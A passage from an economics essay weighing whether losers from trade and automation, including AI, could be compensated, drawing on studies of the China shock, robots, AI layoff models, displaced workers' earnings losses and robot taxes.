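The theorem assumes that workers move freely between industries, so that everyone with the same skills earns the same wage, but workers often stay where they are. Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2021), in *Slicing the Pie*, studied the "China shock", the surge in Chinese imports that began around 2000. They found that where Americans lived affected their gains and losses more than their education, age or sex did. Most groups gained, but groups containing 15.9 percent of the population lost.

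### How much the United States gained from Chinese imports

Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2018), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, estimate the total effect with a model of 38 countries, 50 US states and 22 industries. They work out how much more productive Chinese industries must have become between 2000 and 2007 to explain the rise in US imports. They then run the model with and without that improvement and compare the results.

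They find that Chinese competition raised American welfare by 0.2 percent, equivalent to an extra $100 for a household that spends $50,000 a year. It also eliminated about 550,000 manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment over those years. Construction and services grew because they could buy cheaper materials, and construction gained about 50,000 jobs. Across the more than 1,000 combinations of state and industry in the model, the effect on welfare ranged from a loss of about 0.8 percent to a gain of 1 percent.

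A gain of 0.2 percent is small enough for the choice of model to matter. A 2015 draft by Caliendo and colleagues, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics*, put the gain at 6.7 percent in the long run and 0.2 percent in the short run. Even the final version assumes that wages adjust freely and that people correctly foresee how the economy will change. But employers rarely cut pay in dollar terms and tend to lay people off instead. When Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez (2026) built this into a similar model in *Trade with Nominal Rigidities*, it removed about two-thirds of the US gain. The working-paper version (Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues, 2020) counts 18 states that lost overall but would have gained if wages could fall.

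All these estimates of the total are still positive, as the first premise requires. In the published version of their study, Galle and colleagues (2023) report that some groups lose up to four times the average gain, but that giving more weight to poorer people's losses, within a plausible range, barely reduces the national gain.

Studies of other periods also find overall gains from trade. AEI's *The China Shock Revisited Again* describes research by Huang, Kleinman, Liu and Redding, who find that falling trade barriers between 1960 and 2020 reduced America's share of the world economy but raised its total welfare. Caliendo and Parro, reviewing research on US-China trade, conclude that the recent trade war lowered welfare and did not undo the uneven effects of the China shock.

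The case that trade raises total income is therefore stronger than the case that automation does. But the estimated gain from Chinese imports was modest, and millions of people were worse off in the same models.

### The AI Layoff Trap

Rents are one reason firms might automate too much. Another, proposed in two papers from 2026, is that the people firms lay off are also customers.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that each decide how many jobs to hand to AI. In one of its illustrations, scaled here to a wage of $50,000, AI can do a worker's job for $15,000, so the firm saves $35,000. The displaced worker replaces 30 percent of the old wage with other income and so loses $35,000. The worker would have spent half of that money on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales.

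If the industry has seven firms, they share this loss equally. The firm that laid off the worker loses only $2,500 in sales, and its six rivals lose the other $15,000. The firm ignores its rivals' losses when it decides whether to automate.

Each additional job is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop at some point. In this illustration, every firm automates 65 percent of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would stop at 35 percent, and both profits and wages would be higher. But no firm benefits from holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs would still reduce its sales.

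The result depends on how much of their lost wages displaced workers recover, whether through new jobs or government payments.

| Share of lost wages recovered | Jobs each firm automates | Best level for the firms together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 20% |
| 30% | 65% | 35% |
| 70% | 68% | 55% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 120% | 71% | 80% |

If displaced workers recover all their lost income, the industry loses no sales and the problem disappears. If they move into better-paid jobs, they spend more than before and firms automate too little, since most of the extra sales go to rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that building data centres and power plants for AI could create such jobs, but they think incomplete recovery is more likely because workers displaced in the past usually suffered large, lasting losses.

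A monopoly would also avoid the problem, because it would bear the whole loss of sales itself. More competition and more productive AI both make the problem worse, because each firm then automates more to try to take customers from its rivals. Falling wages make automation less attractive, but firms still have an incentive to ignore their rivals' losses.

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, each firm would automate 61 percent of its jobs instead of 65 percent, which is still far above the best level. A more serious limitation is that the model covers only one industry, so it leaves out the sales and jobs created when owners spend or invest their money elsewhere. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of the whole economy would show an even bigger problem, because layoffs in one industry hurt sales in all the others.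 That follows only if total spending falls. Sumner, in comparing automation with imports, assumed that the central bank would prevent such a fall, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model has no central bank.

The model also leaves out the benefit of lower prices. In its basic version, firms produce the same amount whether or not they automate, so prices fall when customers spend less. People who still have their incomes then pay less for the same goods, so much of the harm to rival firms is a pecuniary externality, a loss to sellers that is matched by a gain to buyers.

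But the layoffs can still lower total income for a simpler reason. As in the machine example, automating a job helps the country only if the AI costs less than the worker produces elsewhere. Here the AI costs $15,000, and the worker's new income is also $15,000. Even if the worker earns all of that in a new job, the country only breaks even before the cost of installing the AI, and ends up with less income after it. The loss occurs because displaced workers are idle or in much less productive jobs, and it lasts until they find better work.

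Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that displacement has not yet reached the scale needed for the trap to take effect. They write that the telltale sign would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

### The Reverse Big Push

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, make a related argument about a single city or region. In the older "big push" theory of how poor countries industrialise, a factory may be unprofitable alone but profitable if many open together, because each factory's workers buy the others' products. Banerjee and Wang think AI could set off the same process in reverse.

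In the model, local service firms such as law offices and design studios all use AI already. Each can keep a team of specialists to work with the AI or let it replace some or all of them. A team produces a better service and leaves the firm with more of each dollar it earns, but the firm must pay the team even when business is slow. An automated firm pays for AI only when it has work to do. Those payments go to a supplier outside the region, while specialists spend much of their pay locally.

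Suppose each firm's team of specialists costs $1 million a year, and the specialists spend half their pay on local services. Clients outside the region spend another $1.8 million per firm. After paying for AI, a firm keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales if it has a team and 40 cents if it has replaced the whole team. These figures are invented but satisfy the model's conditions, with wages fixed and owners living elsewhere.

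| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit without a team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | $2.3 million | $1.07 million | $0.92 million |
| Automate | $1.8 million | $0.62 million | $0.72 million |

Each firm earns more by doing what the others do, whether that is keeping its team or automating. Both situations can therefore last, although every firm makes $350,000 more when they all keep their teams. In the Layoff Trap, a firm automates regardless of what its rivals do. Here, it automates because it expects the others to, so fear that the market will shrink could be enough to make it shrink.

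The trap arises only under fairly narrow conditions. Firms keep a team that adds enough value even in a poor market, and they automate even in a rich one if AI is good enough. The trap also disappears if displaced workers quickly find other income to spend locally. In the example, replacing 40 percent of their lost pay would be enough. Flexible wages make the trap less likely because cheaper specialists are easier to rehire. Local ownership of the firms helps less than one might expect, since payments for AI leave the region either way.

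Banerjee and Wang show that a region can lose from automation, but a country might not. They do not count the AI supplier's income as a gain, because the supplier is outside the region. If the supplier is in the same country, some of the region's loss is a gain for people elsewhere in that country, and the national total could still rise. The argument is more worrying for a country that buys its AI from abroad, because the supplier's income goes to another country.

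### How much AI adds to productivity

Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), Acemoglu assumes that firms will profitably use AI for a little under 5 percent of the economy's work within ten years, cutting the cost of that work by an average of roughly 15 percent. Multiplying the two gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.7 percent over the decade. Economists at Goldman Sachs predicted in 2023 that widespread use of AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, or about 16 percent over ten years.

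Labour productivity is output per hour of work, so it also rises when firms invest in more equipment. But much of the disagreement is about how much work AI can take over, which the Goldman economists estimate at about a quarter.

Both forecasts are old by the standards of AI. Acemoglu estimated cost savings from experiments with early chatbots and writing tools. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that Salesforce has since replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents, and that a coding agent used at Goldman Sachs and Infosys lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five. If AI took over a fifth of the economy's work and cut the cost of that work by 30 percent, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 6 percent.

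The 2026 papers suggest that early results from individual firms could overstate or understate the benefit to the economy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a firm's own results overstate it because they leave out its rivals' lost sales. But if new kinds of work take as long to appear as they did after the personal computer, early results will miss much of the eventual gain.

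## How much displaced workers lose, and for how long

In the worked example, each displaced worker's pay falls from $50,000 a year to $40,000 and stays there until retirement. Economists can compare invented figures like these with payroll records that follow real workers for decades after a layoff.

### Pay after a mass layoff

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) uses the quarterly earnings of 5 percent of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. It compares people who left an employer between 1980 and 1986, after working there since at least 1974, with similar people who kept their jobs. It focuses on workers whose employers had shrunk by more than 30 percent, because a firm that cuts so many jobs is probably not just getting rid of its weakest staff.

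Six years after leaving, the displaced workers still earned 25 percent less than expected. Their pay had started to fall about three years before they left, and it hardly recovered after the third year in new work. Colleagues who kept their jobs also fell behind workers at other firms, though by much less.

Pennsylvania had a severe recession in those years, so its workers may have done unusually badly. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They studied men aged 50 or under who had at least three years with their employer and lost their jobs in a mass layoff at a firm with 50 or more workers. Men who lost their jobs in good times earned 25 percent less in the first year and about 10 percent less 10 to 20 years later. Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less at first and 15 to 20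 percent less after 10 to 20 years.

Davis and von Wachter also add up each man's losses over 20 years, discounting future losses by 5 percent a year. The total depends heavily on the unemployment rate in the year of the layoff.

| National unemployment rate | Total loss, in years of previous pay | Total loss for someone who earned $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $53,000 |
| 5–5.9% | 1.56 | $78,000 |
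| 6–6.9% | 1.58 | $79,000 |
| 7–7.9% | 2.07 | $103,500 |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $141,000 |

The average loss over all years is 1.7 years of pay, or about $85,000 for someone who earned $50,000. In the worked example, a loss of $10,000 a year for 20 years comes to about $131,000 by the same method, close to the loss in a deep recession. A loss of about $6,500 a year would match the average, and about $4,000 a year would match a layoff when unemployment is below 5 percent. With the average figure, the 1,000 workers together lose $6.5 million a year instead of $10 million, which makes the standard argument easier to make.

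These averages cover a type of layoff that is worse than most. Davis and von Wachter point out that many people who lose a job, perhaps most, suffer little financial harm. They compare displaced men with men who stayed in their jobs, and the losses shrink by about a quarter if the comparison group also includes people who left their employers for other reasons. The losses do not seem to come from firms laying off their worst workers. When von Wachter and two colleagues compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at other firms, they got very similar results.

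Displaced workers also lose more than money. Davis and von Wachter describe a study of Pennsylvania men who lost stable jobs in the early 1980s. Their death rate rose by up to 100 percent in the first years and was still higher than that of similar workers 20 years later. If the difference lasted for life, it would shorten their lives by 1 to 1.5 years. This is a very bad case, but studies in Sweden and Norway also found more deaths after job loss, despite those countries' universal health insurance and generous benefits. Other research finds that children whose parents lose their jobs do worse at school. DeMartino had such harms in mind when he argued that money cannot make up for every loss.

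### Why the losses last

Part of a long-serving worker's pay depends on the particular job. The worker may know one firm's machines and customers, or may have found a job that suits them unusually well. Some employers also pay more than others for the same work.

Jacobson and colleagues could see where displaced factory workers went next. Those who found work in the same narrow industry were still earning 20 percent less than expected six years later, and those who moved to a different manufacturing industry were earning 18 percent less. Those who left manufacturing altogether were earning 38 percent less. Changing sectors therefore went with much larger losses, but even workers who found very similar jobs lost a fifth of their pay. (Workers who could find only worse jobs may also have been more likely to leave manufacturing, so the move itself may not explain the whole difference.)

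Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied workers in Washington State who lost jobs in the recession that began in 2007. These workers earned less mainly because their hourly pay had fallen, and only 17 percent of the loss came from leaving employers that paid everyone well. Acemoglu and Restrepo counted the extra pay in automated jobs as rent, but if the Washington result also holds for automation, some of that extra pay may have been a return to experience that workers could not take to new jobs.

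Skills can also go out of date while someone still has a job. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job advertisements to measure how quickly each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with what displaced workers earned before and after losing their jobs. They write in a summary of the same title that workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most, largely because they switched occupations. For example, a bookkeeper who has used the same program for 15 years may find, when the firm closes, that other employers want different software, and so take lower-paid work that needs only the old skills.

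The 45 percent is technology's share of what people lose after a layoff, not its share of layoffs. New technology can add to the losses of someone whose job was lost to imports, so an economist who tries to divide the harm between technology and trade will count some of it twice or leave some out.

Losses also depend on local demand for labour. Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers from the Pittsburgh area, where the steel industry was collapsing, lost about $700 more per quarter in the long run than those from around Philadelphia. But they estimate that the average loss would have been only 30 percent smaller if the labour market throughout the state had been as strong as Philadelphia's.

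Economists used to expect people to leave places where work had disappeared, eventually raising wages for those who stayed. The China shock was a large test of this expectation.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, followed American workers and local labour markets from 2000 to 2019. They measured each area's exposure to Chinese imports by how much those imports grew in the industries that employed its people. American demand can also increase imports, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the growth caused by changes in China.

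The table compares an area with another that was one standard deviation less exposed, a large but not extreme difference. The first three rows are percentages of the working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of greater exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age adults with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | slightly more than −1 |

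By 2019 the more exposed area had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs but had gained more than enough other jobs to replace them. A smaller share of its adults had work, however, because the population had grown faster than the number of jobs.

Autor and colleagues attribute the recovery in jobs almost entirely to young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs, rather than to displaced workers. Much of the new work was in low-paying services such as shops, restaurants and hotels. Former factory workers did move into services, but these moves equalled roughly a tenth of the growth in local service jobs.

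Autor and colleagues also tracked people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. In more exposed areas, most of those who had been in the best-paid third of workers had returned to well-paid jobs by 2019. Those from the lowest-paid third were still less likely to have a job and much less likely to have moved up to a well-paid one. Some in the middle third kept their factory jobs but missed the raises they would otherwise have had.

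Contrary to expectation, exposed factory workers were also less likely than others to take a job in another area. Many may have stayed to be near family, since manufacturing regions have an unusually high share of residents born in the same state.

Import competition also hurt people who had never worked in a factory. Autor and colleagues cite studies which found that it reduced local tax revenue and public services and raised the share of children living in poverty. Consumers everywhere benefited from lower prices, while the job losses were concentrated in certain towns. *The China shock*, an earlier review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, discusses both the local harm and the benefits to consumers.

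All these figures compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they cannot show whether the country as a whole gained or lost. The models of total gains from trade estimate that. Some countries also suffered less. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer manufacturing jobs because they sold much more to China, and areas of Japan whose industries faced large increases in Chinese imports gained jobs, partly because their factories could buy cheaper parts.

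### Robots compared with imports

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, used a similar method to study industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble without an operator. For each of 722 American local labour markets, they estimated exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe.

Between 1993 and 2007, American firms added about one robot for every thousand workers. An increase of this size lowered the share of people with a job in an area by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. This amounts to about six jobs lost for each robot. Many of the lost jobs were outside factories, because people who lose factory wages spend less in local shops and on building work.

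The national effect is smaller than the local one, since people elsewhere can buy cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that robots lowered national employment by 0.2 percentage points, or about 400,000 jobs (3.3 per robot), and wages by 0.42 percent. This estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of how areas trade with each other and on assumptions such as a 30 percent cost saving from robots. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, earlier research by Graetz and Michaels compared industries across countries and found that robots raised average wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers.

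| | Robots | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Size: fall in the local employment share | 0.39 percentage points | About 1 percentage point |
| Concentration: main industries | Cars (38% of robots), electronics, plastics and chemicals, metal products | Textiles, clothing, furniture, toys, electronics |
| Speed | Number of robots grew fourfold from 1993 to 2007 | Imports surged after 2001; factory job losses still growing in 2019 |

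Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the local effect of imports was about 2.5 times as large as that of robots. The most exposed third of manufacturing accounted for more than 90 percent of the job losses that Autor and colleagues attribute to Chinese competition. Cheap imports often closed whole factories, while a new robot usually leaves the factory open and still in need of people for other tasks. When a factory closed, all its workers lost their jobs at once and had to compete for the same few openings in town.

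Robots did less harm in total, mostly because there were few of them, but the harm per robot was substantial. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the longer period up to 2014 show smaller employment losses and larger wage losses, possibly because people gradually returned to work for lower pay.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

The clearest sign of harm from AI is among young workers. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a Stanford study of American employment since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By late 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Older workers saw no such fall. Tawil adds that other reputable researchers dispute whether AI has affected the labour market much.

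The Stanford result, a fall limited to young workers in exposed jobs, is what we would expect if AI does the simple tasks that firms used to give beginners. But firms also cut back on beginners first when business slows, and a slump in technology companies would hit many of the same occupations. The result is good evidence that these workers are doing worse, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause.

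### People who were never hired

The fall in young people's employment that the Stanford study found could have happened without layoffs, because firms can also shrink by hiring fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has 100 analysts, and each year 10 leave and it hires 10 graduates to replace them. If AI lets it hire only four graduates a year, it will have 70 analysts after five years. Thirty people will have missed out on a job there, and there will be no way to identify them.

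They can lose as much as laid-off workers do. If each of the 30 takes other work that pays $10,000 a year less, together they lose $300,000 a year, the same as 30 laid-off workers with the same pay cut. But most compensation is for people who have lost a job. Unemployment benefits generally require a work history, and wage insurance covers part of the gap between an old wage and a lower new one. A graduate who never got the first job usually has no work history or old wage to base a claim on.

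People who miss out on one kind of job may still find another that pays as well, as many did during the China shock. Autor and colleagues find that most of the decline in manufacturing jobs came from fewer young people entering well-paying manufacturing industries. The number entering well-paying industries outside manufacturing rose by about as much. These young people had no factory skills to lose and could train for other work, so missing out on factory jobs harmed them far less than losing those jobs harmed older workers. Whether today's graduates can also find other well-paying work depends on how many good jobs AI leaves open to beginners.

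### Whether AI will be another China shock

People who expect AI to cause great harm see the China shock partly as a warning about governments. According to Tawil, one of their arguments is that policymakers failed to protect, retrain or compensate workers who lost jobs to robots and trade, and could fail again.

Others think past shocks are a poor guide because AI will be worse. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Tawil quotes, has predicted that if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution" that eventually benefits workers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that earlier technologies took decades to improve and affected particular sectors, while AI is improving within years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once. If he is right, AI could stop young people from moving into other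 industries, as they did during the China shock, because those industries would be automating too.

Seamans (2026) is more hopeful in *AI and Shocks to Labor Demand, Labor Supply and Labor Mobility*. He argues that when demand falls in one occupation, industry or place, people move to another where it is rising, as they have in the past. He points to freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for short jobs, who have already repositioned themselves in response to AI. He also suggests that AI might make changing occupations easier, because Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that it made customer-service staff more productive and helped the least experienced most.

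Evidence from the China shock supports only part of this. Factory workers did change industries, but often for worse pay, and they became less likely to move to another area. A freelancer can offer a new service without moving, which is much easier than leaving a town where one owns a house. Still, office workers may be better located than factory workers were, because many of them live in large cities, where Lin found that new kinds of work tend to appear.

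The speed of change may matter most. According to Tawil, the people who expect great harm think AI will replace a large share of white-collar work within about ten years. Others expect AI to spread over several decades, because it makes mistakes and firms take a long time to reorganise around it.

If firms shrink over decades, they can do it mostly by not replacing people who retire, and the losses will fall on young people who need a different way into work. If they shrink within a few years, they will have to lay off many experienced staff. Unemployment would then probably rise sharply, and in Davis and von Wachter's data the loss per displaced worker is nearly three times as large at the highest unemployment rates as at the lowest.

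## Whether the losers could be compensated through real taxes

The standard argument's second premise is that governments can move the winners' gains to the losers at a tolerable cost. In the worked example, buyers and owners gain $15 million a year and 1,000 displaced workers lose $10,000 each. Ideally, the government would compensate those workers through lump-sum transfers, which do not depend on anything a person does. It would pay each displaced worker $10,000 a year and charge each winner a fixed amount. Nobody could change what they received or owed by working more or less, so paying the workers $10 million would cost the winners exactly $10 million.

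### Why governments cannot send each person the right amount

To compensate the losers with lump-sum payments, the government would have to know how much each person gained or lost. It can see that somebody earns $40,000, but it cannot easily tell whether that person would have earned $50,000 without the machine, has chosen a less demanding job or has always earned $40,000. Asking people would not help, because everyone has a reason to claim a loss. If the government pays anyone whose income falls, people can qualify by working less, so the payment is no longer lump-sum. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, add that it is costly to separate workers hurt by technology or trade from those who lose jobs in the ordinary turnover of business.

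Paying workers who weren't displaced would quickly use up the gains. The winners' $15 million covers 1,500 payments of $10,000, so after paying the 1,000 losers the government could afford at most 500 mistaken payments. If it paid every worker on $40,000 and only one in ten of them had been displaced, the bill would be $100 million.

Governments therefore rely mostly on taxes and benefits that depend on income, which they can see. These taxes and benefits distort people's decisions about how much to work.

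### What it costs to move a dollar

The winners gain $1.50 for every dollar the workers lose, so they can fully compensate the workers only if transferring a dollar costs the winners less than $1.50. Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* recounts how the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket and asked how much water people would be willing to lose before they stopped.

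Suppose a winner earns $100,000 and pays 30 percent of it in tax. The government raises the rate to 31 percent, which leaves the winner about $1,000 worse off. If the winner responds by working slightly less and earning $99,500, the government collects only $845 more than before, so each extra dollar it raises costs the winner about $1.18. If a displaced worker who receives $1,000 also works a little less, and so pays $100 less in tax, the government has to raise $1,100 to deliver $1,000. With both effects, winners give up about $1.30 for each dollar that displaced workers receive. In the worked example, the winners would pay $13 million and keep $2 million.

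The losses from transferring money through real taxes may be larger. *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates from 2012 American tax returns that giving the poor a dollar by changing income taxes costs the rich roughly $1.50 to $2. At $1.50, the winners in the worked example would have to hand over their entire gain, and at $2 they would have to hand over $20 million, which is more than they gained. But workers on $40,000 are not the poorest people, and many of the buyers are not rich, so the cost in this case would probably be lower.

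Hendren uses these costs as distributional weights. The weights measure how hard it is to transfer money through taxes, so even someone who refuses to compare people's welfare has a reason to use them. The weight of 1.5 that reduced the worked example's aggregate gain to zero, by contrast, was a moral judgment.

### Compensating the compensation

The calculation so far treats wages as fixed. In *Generalized compensation principle*, Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023) work out what happens when taxes also change wages.

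Compensating people through the income tax is fairly simple if the tax change doesn't itself affect wages. In an example from the working-paper version of Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2022), everyone's wage falls by 1 percent. Somebody earning $100,000 loses $1,000 before tax but only $712 after tax, so a tax cut of $712 makes up the loss. The new tax rates may lead this person to work a little more or less. That hardly affects their welfare, because they were already working about as much as they wanted to, but it affects how much tax the government collects.

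Now suppose the wage falls by 1 percent only for people who earn about $60,000. They lose $600 before tax and $461 after it. If the government cut taxes by $461 for them and nobody else, people who earn slightly less than $60,000 could get a large tax cut by earning a little more. They would work more, the greater supply of their labor would lower their hourly wage, and they would end up worse off than before the disruption. The government would then have to compensate them too, and it would end up cutting taxes for everyone below $60,000, by amounts that rise with income. The people on $60,000 would get less than $461, because they work fewer hours after the disruption and their wage partly recovers.

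These tax cuts again change how much people work, which changes the wages of others who work alongside them. The government compensates for those changes, and people adjust their hours once more. Schulz and colleagues repeat the calculation until the adjustments settle.

They then check the government's budget. If money is left over once everyone is as well off as before, the government can share it out and make everyone better off. If there is a deficit, they call the disruption not compensable. This is a stricter version of the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners must be able to pay through taxes that governments can collect. A change can raise both total income and tax revenue and still fail if compensation discourages too much work.

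### The bill for American robots

Schulz and colleagues apply this test to one additional robot per thousand American workers, using Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of its effect on wages. The table compares a worker who earns more than 10% of workers (the 10th percentile) with one who earns more than 85% (the 85th percentile).

| | 10th percentile | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $9,500 | About $75,000 |
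| Effect of robots on the wage | −0.76% | +0.06% |
| Compensation if wages were fixed | Tax cut of $73 | Tax rise of $33 |
| Compensation when wages respond | Tax cut of $70 | Tax cut of $58 |
| Change in average tax rate when wages respond | −0.7 percentage points | −0.08 percentage points |

The better-paid worker gains slightly from robots but still gets a tax cut, because the new tax schedule leads people at that income to work more. This lowers their wage, and the government has to compensate them for the loss.

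The government ends up with a deficit of $145, so by Schulz and colleagues' definition, the harm from robots was not compensable. They do not state a unit, but they scale the population to one and use yearly incomes, so this works out as $145 per worker per year, or $14.5 billion for a country with 100 million workers. About a third of the deficit, $47, would arise without any compensation, because lower wages bring in less tax.

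This result does not rule out that the winners from robots could have paid the losers. Firms in the model earn no profits, so it has no robot owners to tax. Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates also miss the benefit of goods that became cheaper everywhere. In the worked example, owners and buyers receive the whole gain, so a test that left them out would fail there too. The result also depends on the wage estimates used. *Compensating welfare losses from economic disruptions* (Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2018) used an earlier set and found that compensation roughly paid for itself. Wages at the 90th percentile rose by 0.5 percent in those estimates but fell slightly in the newer ones, which leaves few winners among workers.

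Large losses are harder to compensate. Schulz and colleagues' formula is exact only for small changes. In their tests of larger changes that mainly hurt the middle class, it makes up at least 95 percent of the losses when wages fall by 1 percent, 78 percent when they fall by 5 percent and 53 percent when they fall by 10 percent. The displaced workers in the worked example lose 20 percent of their pay, and the laid-off men whom Davis and von Wachter studied lost even more in the first year. A formula designed for large shocks might do better. Schulz and colleagues say that their method suits the gradual spread of robots better than an event like the China shock. It also assumes that everyone with the same income suffers the same loss, which is least true when a factory closes.

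Tsyvinski and Werquin treat technology, trade and immigration as one problem, because all three enter the calculation through their effects on wages. Their main example is an arrival of low-skilled immigrants, which lowers the wages of low-skilled natives and raises those of high-skilled natives. A government could use the budget test to check whether such an arrival or a new machine leaves more money to share. This supports the fourth premise for natives' wages, but a full comparison would also have to count the taxes that migrants pay and the services they use.

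### Taxing robots and imports

A government can also tax the new technology. Economists usually advise against this because it leads firms to use more expensive production methods. Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, agree that free trade and no robot tax would be the best policy if governments could make lump-sum transfers or tax every good and every kind of labour separately.

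If a government otherwise has only an income tax, adding a small robot tax can help displaced workers. An income tax treats two people who earn $40,000 alike, even if one lost a better job to a robot and the other chose to work less. A robot tax makes firms keep more of the workers whom robots would replace, which raises those workers' wages directly without helping the person who chose to work less.

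Costinot and Werning estimate that the efficient tax is 1 to 3.7 percent on robots and 0.03 to 0.11 percent on Chinese imports. Robots and Chinese imports had effects of similar size on American wages, but the United States spends much less on robots, so each dollar spent on them changes wages more and justifies a higher tax. In Dizikes's *Should we tax robots?* (2022), Werning describes people who want a steep robot tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

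The best tax on robots may even fall as robots spread. In an example from Costinot and Werning, cheaper machines increase inequality and the government cares only about the worst-off people. The tax still falls, because each additional robot affects wages less than the one before.

They also prove that technological progress is always welcome if the government can tax the new technology. Suppose firms use a machine that costs $40,000 a year, and its price falls to $35,000. Without a tax, firms would buy more machines and displace more workers. A tax of $5,000 keeps the cost to firms at $40,000, so they buy no more machines and no more workers lose their jobs. The government collects $5,000 a year for every machine in use, and it can spend the money on anyone it likes. A lower tax may do better still, but the government always has this option, so the cheaper machine cannot make the country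 worse off. A tariff would work in the same way if the price of an import fell.

This is a stronger defence of automation than the compensation test, because the government does not have to identify the losers. But it must be able to tax the machine, which is easier for a robot arm than for software running on computers abroad.

### Slowing adoption for a while

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that the government should tax robots as long as today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, remain in the labour force. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose their skills with robots in mind. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that cheaper automation could greatly increase inequality under the current American tax system. Robot taxes and a more progressive version of that system would reduce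 inequality, but they find that the loss of efficiency would be substantial.

*Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* (2026) also finds that the best robot tax is zero in its main case. It covers only the long run, after the economy has adjusted, so this result is not evidence against a temporary tax. If machines replace unskilled workers very easily, the best policy in the paper includes a higher consumption tax that pays for transfers to those workers.

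Lehr and Restrepo calculate what temporary taxes would have been best in the past. In their model, a new technology or cheap import lowers wages in certain jobs, and workers gradually leave for better-paid ones. At the rates Lehr and Restrepo estimate, about three-quarters of workers in routine jobs and more than four-fifths of those facing Chinese competition would still be in those jobs after ten years.

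| | Automation of routine jobs | Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who leave affected jobs each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Best tax at first | 7.5–10%, 1985–1995 | 5–10%, 1991–2000 |
| Fastest schedule for cutting the tax to 1% | By 2020 | By 2005 |
| Welfare of affected workers without the tax | −1% to −3% | −9.5% to −12% |
| Welfare of affected workers with the tax | No loss, or a gain of up to 1% | A loss of less than 9% |

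The tax would have fully compensated routine workers as a group but only partly compensated workers exposed to Chinese imports. Workers exposed to imports made up only 1.6 percent of the workforce, but each lost far more than a routine worker did. A tariff of 5 to 10 percent for a decade is too small to offset such large losses, and a much larger one would have cost everyone else more.

Lehr and Restrepo's tariff is at least 45 times as high as Costinot and Werning's, even though both concern Chinese imports. Costinot and Werning look at how imports changed wages at each level of the income distribution. If one worker on $40,000 loses and another on $40,000 gains, the two partly cancel out. Lehr and Restrepo use studies that follow the affected workers, so other people's gains do not offset those workers' losses. They also count a dollar as worth more to people who have become poorer. Their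 calculation is more relevant to compensating displaced workers, although a government in 1991 would not have had their evidence.

A temporary tax gives workers less reason to leave declining jobs. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, they still recommend a tax at the start but would phase it out sooner. They also find that a tax remains useful alongside a more generous safety net.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the same reasoning to Colombia, which cut its tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years from 1990. About 3 percent of workers left the previously protected industries each year. They conclude that Colombia should have cut tariffs more slowly, so that a quarter of its original tariffs remained in 2000. Its rapid cuts would have made sense only if about 20 percent of workers had left each year.

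This does not mean that slower invention would be better. A small tax discourages only the uses of a machine that barely save money, so the country loses little output while the government collects revenue. If the machine improves more slowly, every user pays more and the government collects nothing. Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slower progress in either American case, even without a tax.

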